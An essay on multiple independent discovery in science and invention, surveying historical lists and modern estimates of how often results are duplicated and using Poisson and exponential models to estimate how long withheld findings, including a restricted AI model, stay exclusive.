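# Simultaneous scientific discovery as a base rate for how long secrets hold

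## What is a multiple discovery, and what could it say about secrets?

A multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Historians, sociologists and anthropologists have collected cases for more than a century, mostly to argue about genius: if several people reach a result at about the same time, perhaps none of them was indispensable. The cases also bear on secrecy, because a government that classifies research, or a company that restricts access to an AI model, has it to itself only until someone else finds it. If someone else usually does, the typical wait is an estimate of how long secrecy can keep a discovery exclusive.

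The telephone is a standard case of multiple discovery. According to Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1980), the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell and a caveat from Elisha Gray on 14 February 1876. A caveat reserved three months in which to apply for a patent and carried no exclusive rights (Broadband Breakfast, *Lesson 1*). Both men's designs reproduced sound by passing a varying current through an electromagnet, whose changing field vibrated a diaphragm in Gray's version and a metal reed in Bell's. Gray had sketched his device three days before filing, about two months after thinking of it, and Bell sketched his 24 days after filing. Bell got the patent on 7 March, three days before he first transmitted speech, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1888. The controversy came to include allegations of theft, which matter here because two people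 who reach the same result count as independent only if neither learned it from the other. The surviving papers do not always settle whether one did.

The vocabulary comes largely from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used *multiple* in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) as shorthand for a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, whether in the same week or decades apart. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as the record shows, only one person or team made. A *rediscovery* is an independent finding of something that somebody has already found. Merton was thinking mainly of published results that nobody had noticed, but a result kept secret can be rediscovered in the same way.

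A *base rate* is how often or how fast something happens across a class of comparable cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. A doctor who knows only a patient's age can start from how common a disease is at that age, then adjust as test results come in. Similarly, someone estimating how long a secret will last can start from how often, and how soon, other people have found comparable things.

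### Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas

The theory that discoveries come when their time is ripe is itself a multiple discovery, as Merton pointed out. He traced its main elements back some 350 years to Francis Bacon, and counted Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had since noticed that multiple discoveries happen or reached the same conclusion about why.

The modern history of multiple discovery begins with the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber. *The Superorganic* (1917; abridged edition 2013) argued against the belief that heredity explains civilisation. Kroeber held that every large population produces able people at a steady rate, but that what they discover depends on the knowledge they are born into. The evidence was a long list of coincidences. Priestley and Scheele both discovered oxygen. Cailletet and Pictet both liquefied it, in the same month of 1877. Adams and Leverrier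 both predicted the planet Neptune, and two expeditions reached the South Pole in the same summer. Kroeber also included Bell and Gray, rivals for the telephone patent, and remarked that the legal decision between them rested on an interval of hours, though the difference between an application and a caveat probably mattered more.

Two of Kroeber's cases concern discoveries made decades before the world used them. Charles Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and kept it largely private for about twenty years, until Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the same idea and prompted him to publish. Kroeber was sure that if both men had died early, others close behind would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time". Gregor Mendel did publish, in 1865, but biologists ignored his paper until 1900, when three of them independently found the same laws of heredity within a few weeks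 of each other. Kroeber expected that without those three, six others would have found the laws within the year.

Both predictions are bold, and Kroeber had no way to check either. The Mendel case is a good example of a triple rediscovery, but it also shows that a published result can go unrepeated for 35 years. Kroeber's explanation was that biology was not ready for it. That may well be right, but then the theory allows for long waits as well as short ones, because when a finding is far ahead of its field, nobody else may be close to making it.

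Other anthropologists thought that Kroeber had left too little room for the individual. Alexander Goldenweiser replied in the same year that innovators inevitably put something of themselves into what they make, according to Savage Minds' *Responses to the Superorganic* (2013). If so, no two discoverers produce exactly the same thing, and anyone who counts multiples has to decide how similar two findings must be.

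William Ogburn, a sociologist, and Dorothy Thomas ran into that difficulty in 1922, when they compiled the list on which most later discussion rests. "Are Inventions Inevitable?" listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Some were nearly simultaneous, such as the observation of sunspots by four men in 1611, but more than a century separates the two men credited with the doctrine of the parallel angle in geometry. The telescope has nine claimants, several of them in dispute. Ogburn and Thomas followed the standard histories of each science, put question marks beside doubtful names and dates, and left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's and Harvey's contributions seemed too different.

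The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a collection of anecdotes shows only that multiples are possible, not how often they happen. The list has no denominator, so its hundred and fifty cases might be most of the important discoveries of three centuries or a tiny fraction of them. Later researchers have tried to supply a denominator, with very different results. Ogburn pointed out that even a striking list of inventions made only once would prove nothing either, because once an invention is widely known nobody has any occasion to invent it again. Ogburn thought that somebody was very likely to combine the boat and the steam engine once both existed, but was much less sure about the wheel, which seems to have had a single origin.

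### Merton's thesis and its condition

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, multiple discovery is normal and needs no special theory. Singletons are the exceptions, and they usually occur because the first announcement stopped other people from making the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes them as forestalled multiples.

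Suppose two chemists are working toward the same reaction and one publishes in March. The other, who would have finished in October, reads the paper and turns to something else. The histories will then name one discoverer, although a second discovery was only seven months away. Science has even built institutions to help researchers avoid such duplication. Merton mentions the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American service meant partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript only to learn that someone else had done the work. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Eugene Garfield (2004) recalls that one of the stated goals of his Science Citation Index, a database that links papers to the later papers citing them, was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. The better such services work, the fewer multiples the record will contain,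 however many people were working toward the same result.

Merton's main evidence for these invisible rivals was how scientists behave. They keep quiet about early results for fear that others will get there first, publish too soon, and quarrel bitterly over priority. In a sample of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second only to curiosity as a motive for their work. Even scientists known for not caring about priority turn out to care. The surgeon William Halsted, whom Harvey Cushing described as indifferent to priority, claimed in a letter to have anticipated all of another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. The letter appears in the same book where Merton found Cushing's remark quoted.

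This is good evidence that scientists *believe* their rivals are close. It is weaker evidence that the rivals really were close, and weakest for fields with few researchers, who have less reason to worry. Merton's thesis is also hard to refute from published science, since a defender can always claim that a singleton would have become a multiple if its announcement hadn't stopped other researchers. Unannounced findings are a much better test, because they gave rivals no reason to stop. Merton had at least one such case available. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

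Merton still thought genius mattered. In his view, others would eventually have found everything a great scientist discovered, but it would have taken many lesser scientists to do it. A secret that came from one exceptional mind might therefore be rediscovered in parts by different people, with some parts found long after the others.

In the 1963 paper, Merton attached a condition to the word "eventually". He was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by funding only one team per problem. They could cite the theory of multiples itself, and argue that an inevitable discovery need not be paid for twice. Merton answered that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Histories of multiples name the scientists who succeeded but seldom record how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what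 competence, must work on a given kind of problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If too few work on it, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

A little arithmetic makes the point plainer. Let *n* teams work on a problem, and let each have the same chance *p* of solving it in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them succeeds that year is

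1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each team has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem within the year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent with twenty independent teams and just under 10 per cent with two. The problem is equally hard in both cases, so a discovery that seems ripe may mostly reflect how many teams are working on it. For most historical discoveries, there is no record of how many teams were trying or what chance each had.

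### The argument about secrecy

Merton was writing about open science and research budgets. To turn the theory of multiples into a claim about secrets takes three premises:

1. Someone else would find any important result again.
2. The wait for that second finding is short.
3. Secrecy does not stop others from searching.

Secrecy can therefore keep a finding from others only until someone else discovers it, at most. If this conclusion is sound, it applies to any organised withholding of findings, from classified research to an AI model that its developer keeps from the public. As early as 1970, advisers to the Pentagon gave a numerical estimate of how long secrets could hold.

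The words "at most" are needed because a secret can leak before anyone rediscovers it, when someone discloses it, steals it or takes it to a new employer. Rediscovery ends the first finder's monopoly, but the second finder may also have reasons to keep quiet, in which case two parties hold the secret and nobody else learns it. Merton made the related point about open science that a discovery does not become common knowledge merely because somebody has made it.

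The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. Some important results may depend on a rare person, a unique instrument or a lucky accident. A secret of that sort could last indefinitely, however quickly people repeat ordinary results. Or others may be bound to make the same discovery, but take as long as biologists took to rediscover Mendel's laws. Secrecy would then have a limit, but one too distant to matter to most people who keep secrets.

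The easiest assumption to overlook is that the search goes on regardless. In open science, a researcher who has not yet heard of a rival's success carries on much as before. But secrecy might hide the fact that a problem has a solution, so that outsiders never think it worth trying, or a secret project might recruit the ablest people in the field, who would then no longer count as outsiders. Either would lower *n* in the arithmetic above and make the waits in open science a poor guide to how long a secret lasts.

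## How often is the same discovery made more than once?

The duplication rate is the share of discoveries in a body of work that were made by more than one person or team within the period observed. Estimates range from about 0.02 per cent, based on contested patent applications, to more than 50 per cent, based on a review of famous inventions. Researchers have studied discoveries of very different importance, over periods from a few months to more than a century, and they haven't agreed on what makes two discoveries the same.

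### Lists of famous cases

Merton's 1961 paper described all discoveries as, in principle, multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person. It drew on a study of 264 actual multiples. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, 8 had six, 1 had seven and 2 had nine.

Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, Merton's has no denominator, because it leaves out the singletons. One way round the problem is to estimate their number from the shape of the list. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that multiples might follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many opportunities and a small chance at each. If a possible discovery attracts μ independent discoverers on average, the share of discoveries with exactly *k* discoverers is

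P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / *k*!

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the idea in 1978. His *Select Publication Abstracts* reports that the formula accounts for almost all the variation in the numbers of discoverers on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's.

Under the formula, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets give a μ of about 0.85. The ratio of quadruplets to triplets gives about 1.3. If μ is roughly 1, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have exactly one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Multiples then make up about 42 per cent of the discoveries that somebody makes. Simonton drew attention to the possible discoveries that nobody makes. If there are so many of them, scientific progress is much less inevitable than Kroeber and Ogburn supposed.

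The 42 per cent figure is fragile, though. Simonton also concluded that the lists may leave out a great many multiples, particularly those with few discoverers. If Merton missed half of the doublets, μ falls to about 0.43 and the share of multiples to 20 per cent. The calculation also gives every discovery the same μ, although some problems attract dozens of researchers and others only one. The historians who compiled the lists were reading about the problems that attracted dozens.

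A better method is to choose the discoveries first and look for duplicates afterwards. The writer Brian Potter did this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Potter kept the roughly 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 and searched the history of each for parallel work, which could take any of three forms:

- A description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs did, but probably never built one.
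- A serious attempt that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, the approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.
- A success or near-success, such as the jet engines that Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s.

Potter found parallel work of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent), and parallel successes or near-successes for 72 (38 per cent). Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. More than thirty people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick got one working in 1831. The rates varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions. They also showed no clear trend over the 170 years, although parallel successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century.

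The 38 per cent matters more for secrecy. Lilienfeld's patent would not have given anyone a working transistor, so it would not have ended Bell Labs' monopoly if the company had kept the device secret. For the other 33 inventions there were only descriptions or failed attempts, but these do show that somebody was searching.

### Surveys of whole fields

Potter's inventions are still a selected sample, because timelines of world history leave out minor improvements, such as a slightly better valve. Surveys of ordinary research, several of which Clancy brought together, give much lower rates.

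The oldest is a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63 per cent said that someone had anticipated their work at least once, and 16 per cent said this had happened more than once. Hagstrom also asked how worried they were about being anticipated in their current research, and 1.2 per cent answered that it had already happened. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and therefore doubles the figure to about 2.5 per cent per project.

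A questionnaire relies on scientists to judge whether a rival's paper contains their result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses something closer to a complete record, the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in this shared archive before publication. The archive keeps the structure confidential until release, usually two to six months after deposit. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure becomes public, neither can have copied it from the archive.

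In one of these races, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited its own a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team, which had collected its data seven months before Irvine did, learned of the other structure while its paper was under review.

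Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample, or just under 5 per cent. Their count excludes ties and races decided by less than two weeks. In the published paper, rivals beat 2.9 per cent of projects to release. Clancy, working from an earlier version of the study, instead gives 2.9 per cent as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer.

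Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists to estimate the risk of being scooped on a very promising project that they had just finished. The 768 respondents put it at 27 per cent on average. The actual figure was 8.1 per cent, even among high-profile projects, which Hill and Stein selected to resemble the one in the question. The biologists therefore overestimated the risk more than threefold, unless they were also thinking of papers that overlapped with theirs more loosely, a possibility Hill and Stein acknowledge. At least in this field, an overestimate of that size would weaken Merton's inference that scientists feared being anticipated because their rivals really were close behind.

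Deryc Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical terms that first appeared in evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use afterwards, assuming that a new term usually marks an idea borrowed from another field. Of 3,488 such terms, 197, or 5.6 per cent, entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is more likely 2 or 3 per cent, because some of those papers may have had the same author.

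Michaël Bikard (2020) used citations to identify simultaneous discoveries. When later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in one pair of brackets, they probably regard them as reporting the same finding. An algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Many of the paired papers had appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers gives less than 0.04 per cent, but most papers could not have qualified. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and the algorithm needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both. The rate among eligible papers would be close to 4 per cent if only one paper in a hundred met those conditions, and about 0.4 per cent if one in ten did. The method also misses any discovery for which one team got nearly all the citations.

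Patents give both the lowest estimate and one of the higher ones. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and calculates a rate of 0.02 per cent, even if every decision concerned a real case of simultaneous invention. But this count misses inventors who learned of a rival's patent and gave up before applying.

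The higher estimate comes from applications that examiners rejected because somebody had already patented the idea. Clancy builds it up in three steps:

1. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty.
2. Many applicants get round such a rejection by narrowing their claims, which suggests that the two inventions only overlapped. In another large sample, examiners raised the objection against 56 per cent of applications, and 32 per cent of applications ended without a patent. If lack of novelty had caused every one of those failures, it would have been fatal in 32/56, or 57 per cent, of the cases where it came up.
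3. Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives 8 per cent.

Over roughly a decade, at most about 8 per cent of patents had a later applicant who lost out for having the same idea. Clancy calls this an upper bound but doesn't rely on it heavily. Some of those applicants were probably copying a patent they had read. Other people who could have reinvented something never tried, because a search showed it already existed.

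### Why the estimates differ

| Evidence | What counts as a repeat | Time in which it could occur | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent interferences | A formal contest over who invented first | Usually a few years at most | 0.02% of successful applications |
| Bikard's twins | Two papers that others cite together | Usually months | Under 0.04% of papers |
| Hagstrom's survey | The scientist's own judgement | One project | 1.2% so far, perhaps 2.5% in all |
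| Hill and Stein | The same or a similar protein | The months between deposit and release | 2.9% of projects |
| Painter's keywords | The same new technical term | One calendar year | 5.6% of terms |
| Novelty rejections | A later application that fails | About a decade | Up to 8% of patents |
| Potter, successes | A device that works or nearly works | No limit | 38% of major inventions |
| Potter, any effort | Also descriptions and failed attempts | No limit | 55% of major inventions |

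Much of the gap between the 1.2 per cent and 63 per cent reported by Hagstrom's respondents comes from the period each figure covers, since the first concerned a single unfinished project and the second a whole career. If the chance of losing a project to a rival is 2.5 per cent, a scientist who has completed forty projects has a 64 per cent chance of having lost at least one.

In structural biology, the time between a first discovery and news of it reaching others limits how many repeat discoveries can be counted, because later findings no longer count as independent. Hill and Stein's main count includes only teams that had already deposited a finished structure when a rival's became public. They also looked for teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited anything. Where the records allowed the comparison, they found 1,778 of these, against 979 that had deposited a structure.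 Including both groups nearly triples the number of scooped teams, but still leaves out those who gave up when they saw the rival's paper.

More important discoveries are also more likely to be made more than once. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that teams had raced for received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that more frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been anticipated by others, even after allowing for how much they published. Clancy reports that examiners were more likely to cite more valuable patents against later applications, with value judged by citations, lawsuits and whether the owner kept paying to renew the patent.

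Together, the two effects could bring the surveys' results close to Potter's. High-profile protein projects had a rate of 8.1 per cent, and counting unfinished work nearly tripled the number of scooped teams. If the increase were the same for high-profile projects, which nobody has checked, their rate would be a little over 20 per cent, with a window of perhaps two years. Potter got 38 per cent for successes, with no time limit.

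Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the effort historians put into famous inventions. They have spent more than a century looking for forerunners of the telephone, but nobody has done the same for an average patent. Potter considered repeating the exercise with less prominent inventions, but thought it would be hard because hardly anyone has written about them.

### What counts as the same discovery?

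Later scholars have made versions of Goldenweiser's objection to Kroeber that no two people make quite the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a class of inventions with its members. Several people invented "the telegraph", but they built different devices with the same name. The historian Edward Constant made a similar case in 1978 about steam turbines. Potter counts Gustaf de Laval's turbine of 1882 and Charles Parsons's of 1884 as a multiple, but de Laval's had a single wheel that spun extremely fast, while Parsons's passed the steam through a long series of stages.

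In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, under which two scientists have made the same discovery only if it was the central message of both their works. On this basis Patinkin denied that Michał Kalecki or the economists of the Stockholm School had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further and argued that other people decide what counts as a discovery, often long after the event. In Brannigan's reading, Mendel's 1865 paper contributed to a debate about hybrids and became the founding paper of genetics only in 1900, when biologists arguing about priority read their own results into it. If Brannigan is right, Mendel and the later biologists were answering different questions, so the 35 years between them do not measure how long one finding took to be rediscovered.

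Simonton replies that two discoveries can be the same to a greater or lesser degree. If scientists arrive at new ideas by combining old ones, partly by chance, then partial matches should be common and perfect ones rare. This is a reasonable defense of the chance theory, but it doesn't establish how often discoveries are repeated, because anyone counting multiples must still decide how much two discoveries have to overlap to count as the same.

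In structural biology, the choice of what counts as the same discovery is at least explicit. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and an algorithm can compare two chains link by link. Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50 per cent similar. They checked this threshold in their online appendix (2024) and found that losing teams cited the winner almost as often when the proteins were 50 per cent similar as when they were identical, and that the rival papers' titles were just as alike. Large proteins posed another problem, because a team might work out only one component and so anticipate only part of another team's work. About a sixth of the races matched a simple structure against one with several components, and Hill and Stein kept these in their data as partial scoops.

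For a secret, two discoveries should count as the same if the second lets its owner do what the first did. This makes Schmookler's objection somewhat weaker. De Laval's and Parsons's turbines were different machines, but either would have ended a monopoly on getting rotary power from a steam turbine. Neither would have revealed how to build the other, so a secret about Parsons's design would have survived. A strict definition of sameness will therefore tend to make rivals seem slower to match a secret capability than they are, and a loose one will make them seem faster to learn a particular method than they are.

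Independence is equally hard to establish. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber because Hancock apparently began work only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Other cases were less clear. For example, Potter could establish that Werner von Siemens had access to a publication describing Fyodor Pirotsky's work, but not whether Siemens got the idea of an electric tram from him. When historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally believed them.

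*The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) tried to measure how much contact between inventors contributes to parallel invention. It studied engineers who design the radio technology in mobile phone standards. They work for competing firms but meet about every two months, and the organisers publish the attendance lists. Kang and Bekkers compared 12.9 million pairs of patent applications and noted when an examiner had cited one application against the novelty or inventiveness of the other. This happened in about one pair in ten thousand. The chance roughly doubled if both applications followed the same meeting, and it rose by a similar amount or somewhat more if inventors of both had attended in person.

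Conversation may well explain the increase, but applications that follow the same meeting also date from the same couple of months, when the firms were trying to solve the same problems. Engineers who attend the same meetings are also likely to have similar specialities. Kang and Bekkers could not rule out theft either, though they thought it rare among firms that have to keep working together for decades. Still, some of the duplication in open research probably comes from people talking to one another, which a secret project can prevent.

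Patent evidence suggests that ignorance of earlier work explains only part of the overlap between inventions. Until 2000, the US patent office kept applications confidential until it granted a patent, which could take years. It then began to publish most of them after 18 months. Sonja Lück and colleagues (2020), cited by Clancy, found that earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. The reduction roughly measures how many people had reinvented something because they couldn't have known about it. The other conflicts continued even though the earlier application was public, perhaps because applicants hadn't searched properly or had deliberately claimed more than they expected to get.

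### Which discoveries have a backup?

Clancy concludes that for a paper or patent picked at random, probably no one else was close to making the same discovery. The most promising ideas attract many more researchers, so if one team fails to find them, another probably will. Clancy worries most about the discoveries in between, whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for them because nobody yet knows they are worth finding, and if the one scientist working on such an idea drops it, another may not take it up for a very long time.

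Potter doubts this is much of a danger. The timeline includes inventions that people wanted badly at the time, such as a lamp that wouldn't ignite the gas in coal mines, and others whose value emerged later, such as electrical induction. The rate of multiples was high for the list as a whole. Potter admits this is weak evidence, since a proper test would have to separate the two kinds and compare them, which would be very difficult.

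A high overall rate is compatible with Clancy's view. Suppose people recognised the importance of 30 of the 190 inventions only in retrospect, and none of those 30 had a parallel success. The other 160 would then account for all 72 successes, a rate of 45 per cent, and the overall rate would still be 38 per cent. The timeline also leaves out the cases that would best support Clancy, because no list of historic inventions can include an important idea that someone abandoned and nobody has thought of since.

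The disagreement matters for secrecy because outsiders can often see what a secret project is trying to do. When many of them want the same result, the figures for major inventions are a better starting point. A finding that surprised even its discoverer is less like the jet engine, and a rate taken from famous inventions would probably overstate how easy it is to rediscover.

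## How does a rate of duplication become an expected lifetime for a secret?

The rediscovery rate, λ (lambda), links a duplication rate, which is a share of discoveries, to a lifetime, which is a length of time. It is the chance per unit of time that someone else finds a withheld result, given that nobody else has found it yet. It covers only independent discovery, so leaks, which can end a secret sooner, need a separate estimate.

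### A constant rate

In the simplest model, λ is constant. A secret that has lasted twenty years is then as likely to be lost in the next year as one that began yesterday, just as an old radioactive atom is no more likely to decay than a new one.

To get the chance that a secret survives for a time *t*, divide that time into *n* short steps. In each step, others have a chance of about λ*t*/*n* of finding the secret, so it survives all the steps with probability (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

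S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*),

where e is about 2.718. The mean life is 1/λ. The half-life, the time by which others have found half of a group of secrets, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

If λ is 0.1 a year, the mean life is ten years and the half-life is 6.9 years. The mean is longer because a few secrets last a very long time. A tenth of secrets last less than 13 months and a tenth last more than 23 years, so even a government that knew λ exactly could not confidently predict when others would find a particular secret.

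Surveys of open science don't measure λ directly. They count how often a second team finishes within the window, *u*, that news of the first discovery takes to arrive. A discovery gets through the window without a repeat with probability e^(−λ*u*), so the duplication rate is

*p* = 1 − e^(−λ*u*),

and therefore

λ = −ln(1 − *p*)/*u*.

In structural biology, rivals released their results first in 2.9 per cent of projects. If the window is one year, the annual rate λ is −ln(0.971), or 0.029, and a secret's half-life is about 24 years. If 10 per cent of projects were duplicated each year, λ would be 0.105 and the half-life about 6.6 years.

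The one-year window is an assumption, and the half-life depends on it as much as on *p*. Structural biologists usually release a structure two to six months after depositing it. If the true window is four months, the same 2.9 per cent gives a half-life of less than eight years. The table applies the formula to several rates from open research, treating each as the share of discoveries that someone else repeats within the window.

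| Evidence | *p* | *u* | λ per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein projects | 2.9% | 1 year | 0.029 | 24 years |
| Protein projects | 2.9% | 4 months | 0.088 | 8 years |
| High-profile protein projects | 8.1% | 4 months | 0.25 | 2.7 years |
| The same, with a rough allowance for unfinished work | 20% | 2 years | 0.11 | 6 years |
| Patents that blocked a later application | 8% | 10 years | 0.008 | 83 years |

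Clancy converts the patent figure into a rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, but the resulting half-life is probably much too long for a secret, because would-be inventors can stop when they find an existing patent but have no such warning about a secret. Potter's 38 per cent for major inventions cannot go into the table because the count had no time limit, so there is no *u* to divide by.

Clancy uses the constant-rate model to ask what happens to an idea when the only person working on it gives up. The same calculation applies to a secret, since in both cases nobody else hears of the idea. If others have a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. If 2 to 3 per cent is instead the chance over a two-year project, the chance that nobody publishes rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. At 10 per cent a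 year, which Clancy thinks possible for important ideas, it falls to 12 per cent.

### Theorems proved twice

A mathematical problem sometimes goes unsolved for decades and is then solved twice within months. The computer scientist Richard Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan tried to explain this using the same model in the opposite direction. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton, 2011) treats proofs as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. If other researchers produce half a proof per decade on average, and news of the first proof takes three months to spread, the chance of a second, independent proof in that time is 1 − e^(−0.0125), or 1.24 per cent.

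For a more realistic rate, Lipton took five results that two people or teams had reached independently and asked how long each question had been open:

- 37 years for the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, counting from Riemann's paper of 1859
- 53 years for van der Waerden's conjecture about matrices
- 22 years for a result about how much memory computations need
- 20 years for a method of finding nearly shortest routes between points on a plane
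- as little as 6 years for the discovery of NP-complete problems, a class of problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

The average is about 27 years, which Lipton rounded to 25. If mathematicians generously allow a one-year window, about one prominent theorem in 25 should have two independent discoverers.

By these figures, such a proof would stay hidden for 25 years on average, with a half-life of about 17 years. The sample is biased towards short waits because it leaves out every problem that is still open. Lipton nevertheless suspected that the estimated wait was too long, since shared discoveries seemed more common than one in 25 in the fields he knew best. He considered counting second proofs that came either before or after a given proof, which would at least double that rate, but he remained puzzled. If his impression is right, something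 in the constant-rate model is wrong, and a hidden proof would probably last less than 25 years.

### Why recorded gaps are short

A seemingly easier way to estimate how long secrets last is to collect multiples and average the time between the first discovery and the second. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin both proved the prime number theorem in 1896, and the two proofs of van der Waerden's conjecture date from 1979 and 1980. Averaging such gaps would give an estimate of a few months.

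The average gap between recorded duplicate discoveries would badly underestimate how long a secret lasts, because of truncation. Publication stops most later discoverers, so the long gaps go unrecorded. Take 1,000 discoveries with a λ of 0.1 a year, and suppose that news of each takes a year to spread. Others repeat about 95 of them within the year, after an average of just under six months. The other 905 are recorded as singletons. If all the discoverers had kept quiet and the rate had stayed the same, others would eventually have found all 1,000, after an average of ten years.

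The average recorded gap is

1/λ − *u*/(e^(λ*u*) − 1).

When λ is small compared with 1/*u*, this is close to *u*/2, because second discoveries are about equally likely at any point in the window and their average time is near the middle. The table shows how little the gap depends on λ when the window is one year.

| λ per year | True mean wait | Share repeated within a year | Average recorded gap |
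|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 1% | 6.0 months |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 9.5% | 5.9 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 63% | 5.0 months |

The true wait for a second discovery varies a hundredfold, but the recorded gap varies by only a month. Short gaps between multiples are therefore evidence that news travels fast, and almost no evidence that secrets are short-lived. The share of discoveries that somebody repeats is far more informative about how long secrets last, but lists of famous multiples don't include it. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, describes a chance model in which communication makes multiples look approximately simultaneous just by restricting later discoveries.

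Longer gaps appear in the record where news failed to spread. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes one of more than a century. Others come from published results that nobody noticed, which Merton compared to signals lost in noise. For the people who missed it, an overlooked paper is much like a secret, and the wait for rediscovery is not truncated.

*Re-inventing Willis* describes repeated discoveries of the branching process, a model of how a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random number of descendants. Bienaymé and Cournot discovered it in 1845–47. Galton and Watson found it again in 1873–75, Fisher in 1922, three other researchers in 1929–30, Shockley and Pierce in 1938, Flory in 1941, and Hawkins and Ulam in 1944. Counting from the first year given for each discovery, the six gaps between discoveries range from 3 to 49 years and average 16.5. Two related models, Yule's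 of 1925 and Simon's of 1955, were first rediscovered after 24 and 37 years.

These waits are a better guide to how long a secret might last than the few months between two proofs. They are still a biased sample, because nobody compiles lists of overlooked results that were never found again. The branching process was also useful in several fields, each with its own people looking for it. Researchers may overlook a paper because few of them care about its subject, whereas a secret often concerns something that many people want. An average over all recorded gaps would mix such cases with simultaneous proofs, so it would depend mainly on how many of each the compiler had included.

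### What the number of discoverers can show

Lists of multiples also record how many people made each discovery. In Price's Poisson model, μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery. If λ is constant, μ equals λ multiplied by the length of the search. A μ of 1 could come from one year of searching at a λ of 1 per year or from fifty years at 0.02, so μ alone cannot give a half-life.

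In Price's model, one person's success has no effect on anyone else's chances, so the probability that nobody else ever makes the same discovery is e^(−μ), where μ is the average number of people who make each discovery. Merton's list suggests a μ of about 0.85 to 1, which puts this probability between 37 and 43 per cent. Taken literally, the model implies that more than a third of comparable secrets would never be rediscovered.

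Simonton defended the chance account in 1979 with a larger collection of 579 multiples and data on 789 scientists and inventors. He tested it against the genius theory and the zeitgeist theory, in which the spirit of the age makes a discovery ripe. The chance account did best on his four tests, and the zeitgeist theory came second.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that discoverers communicate. They proposed a "negative contagious" Poisson distribution, in which each discovery makes another less likely because news of it discourages other people. In an ordinary Poisson distribution, the variance in the number of discoverers equals the mean. Negative contagion makes the variance smaller, and positive contagion, in which one discovery encourages more, makes it larger.

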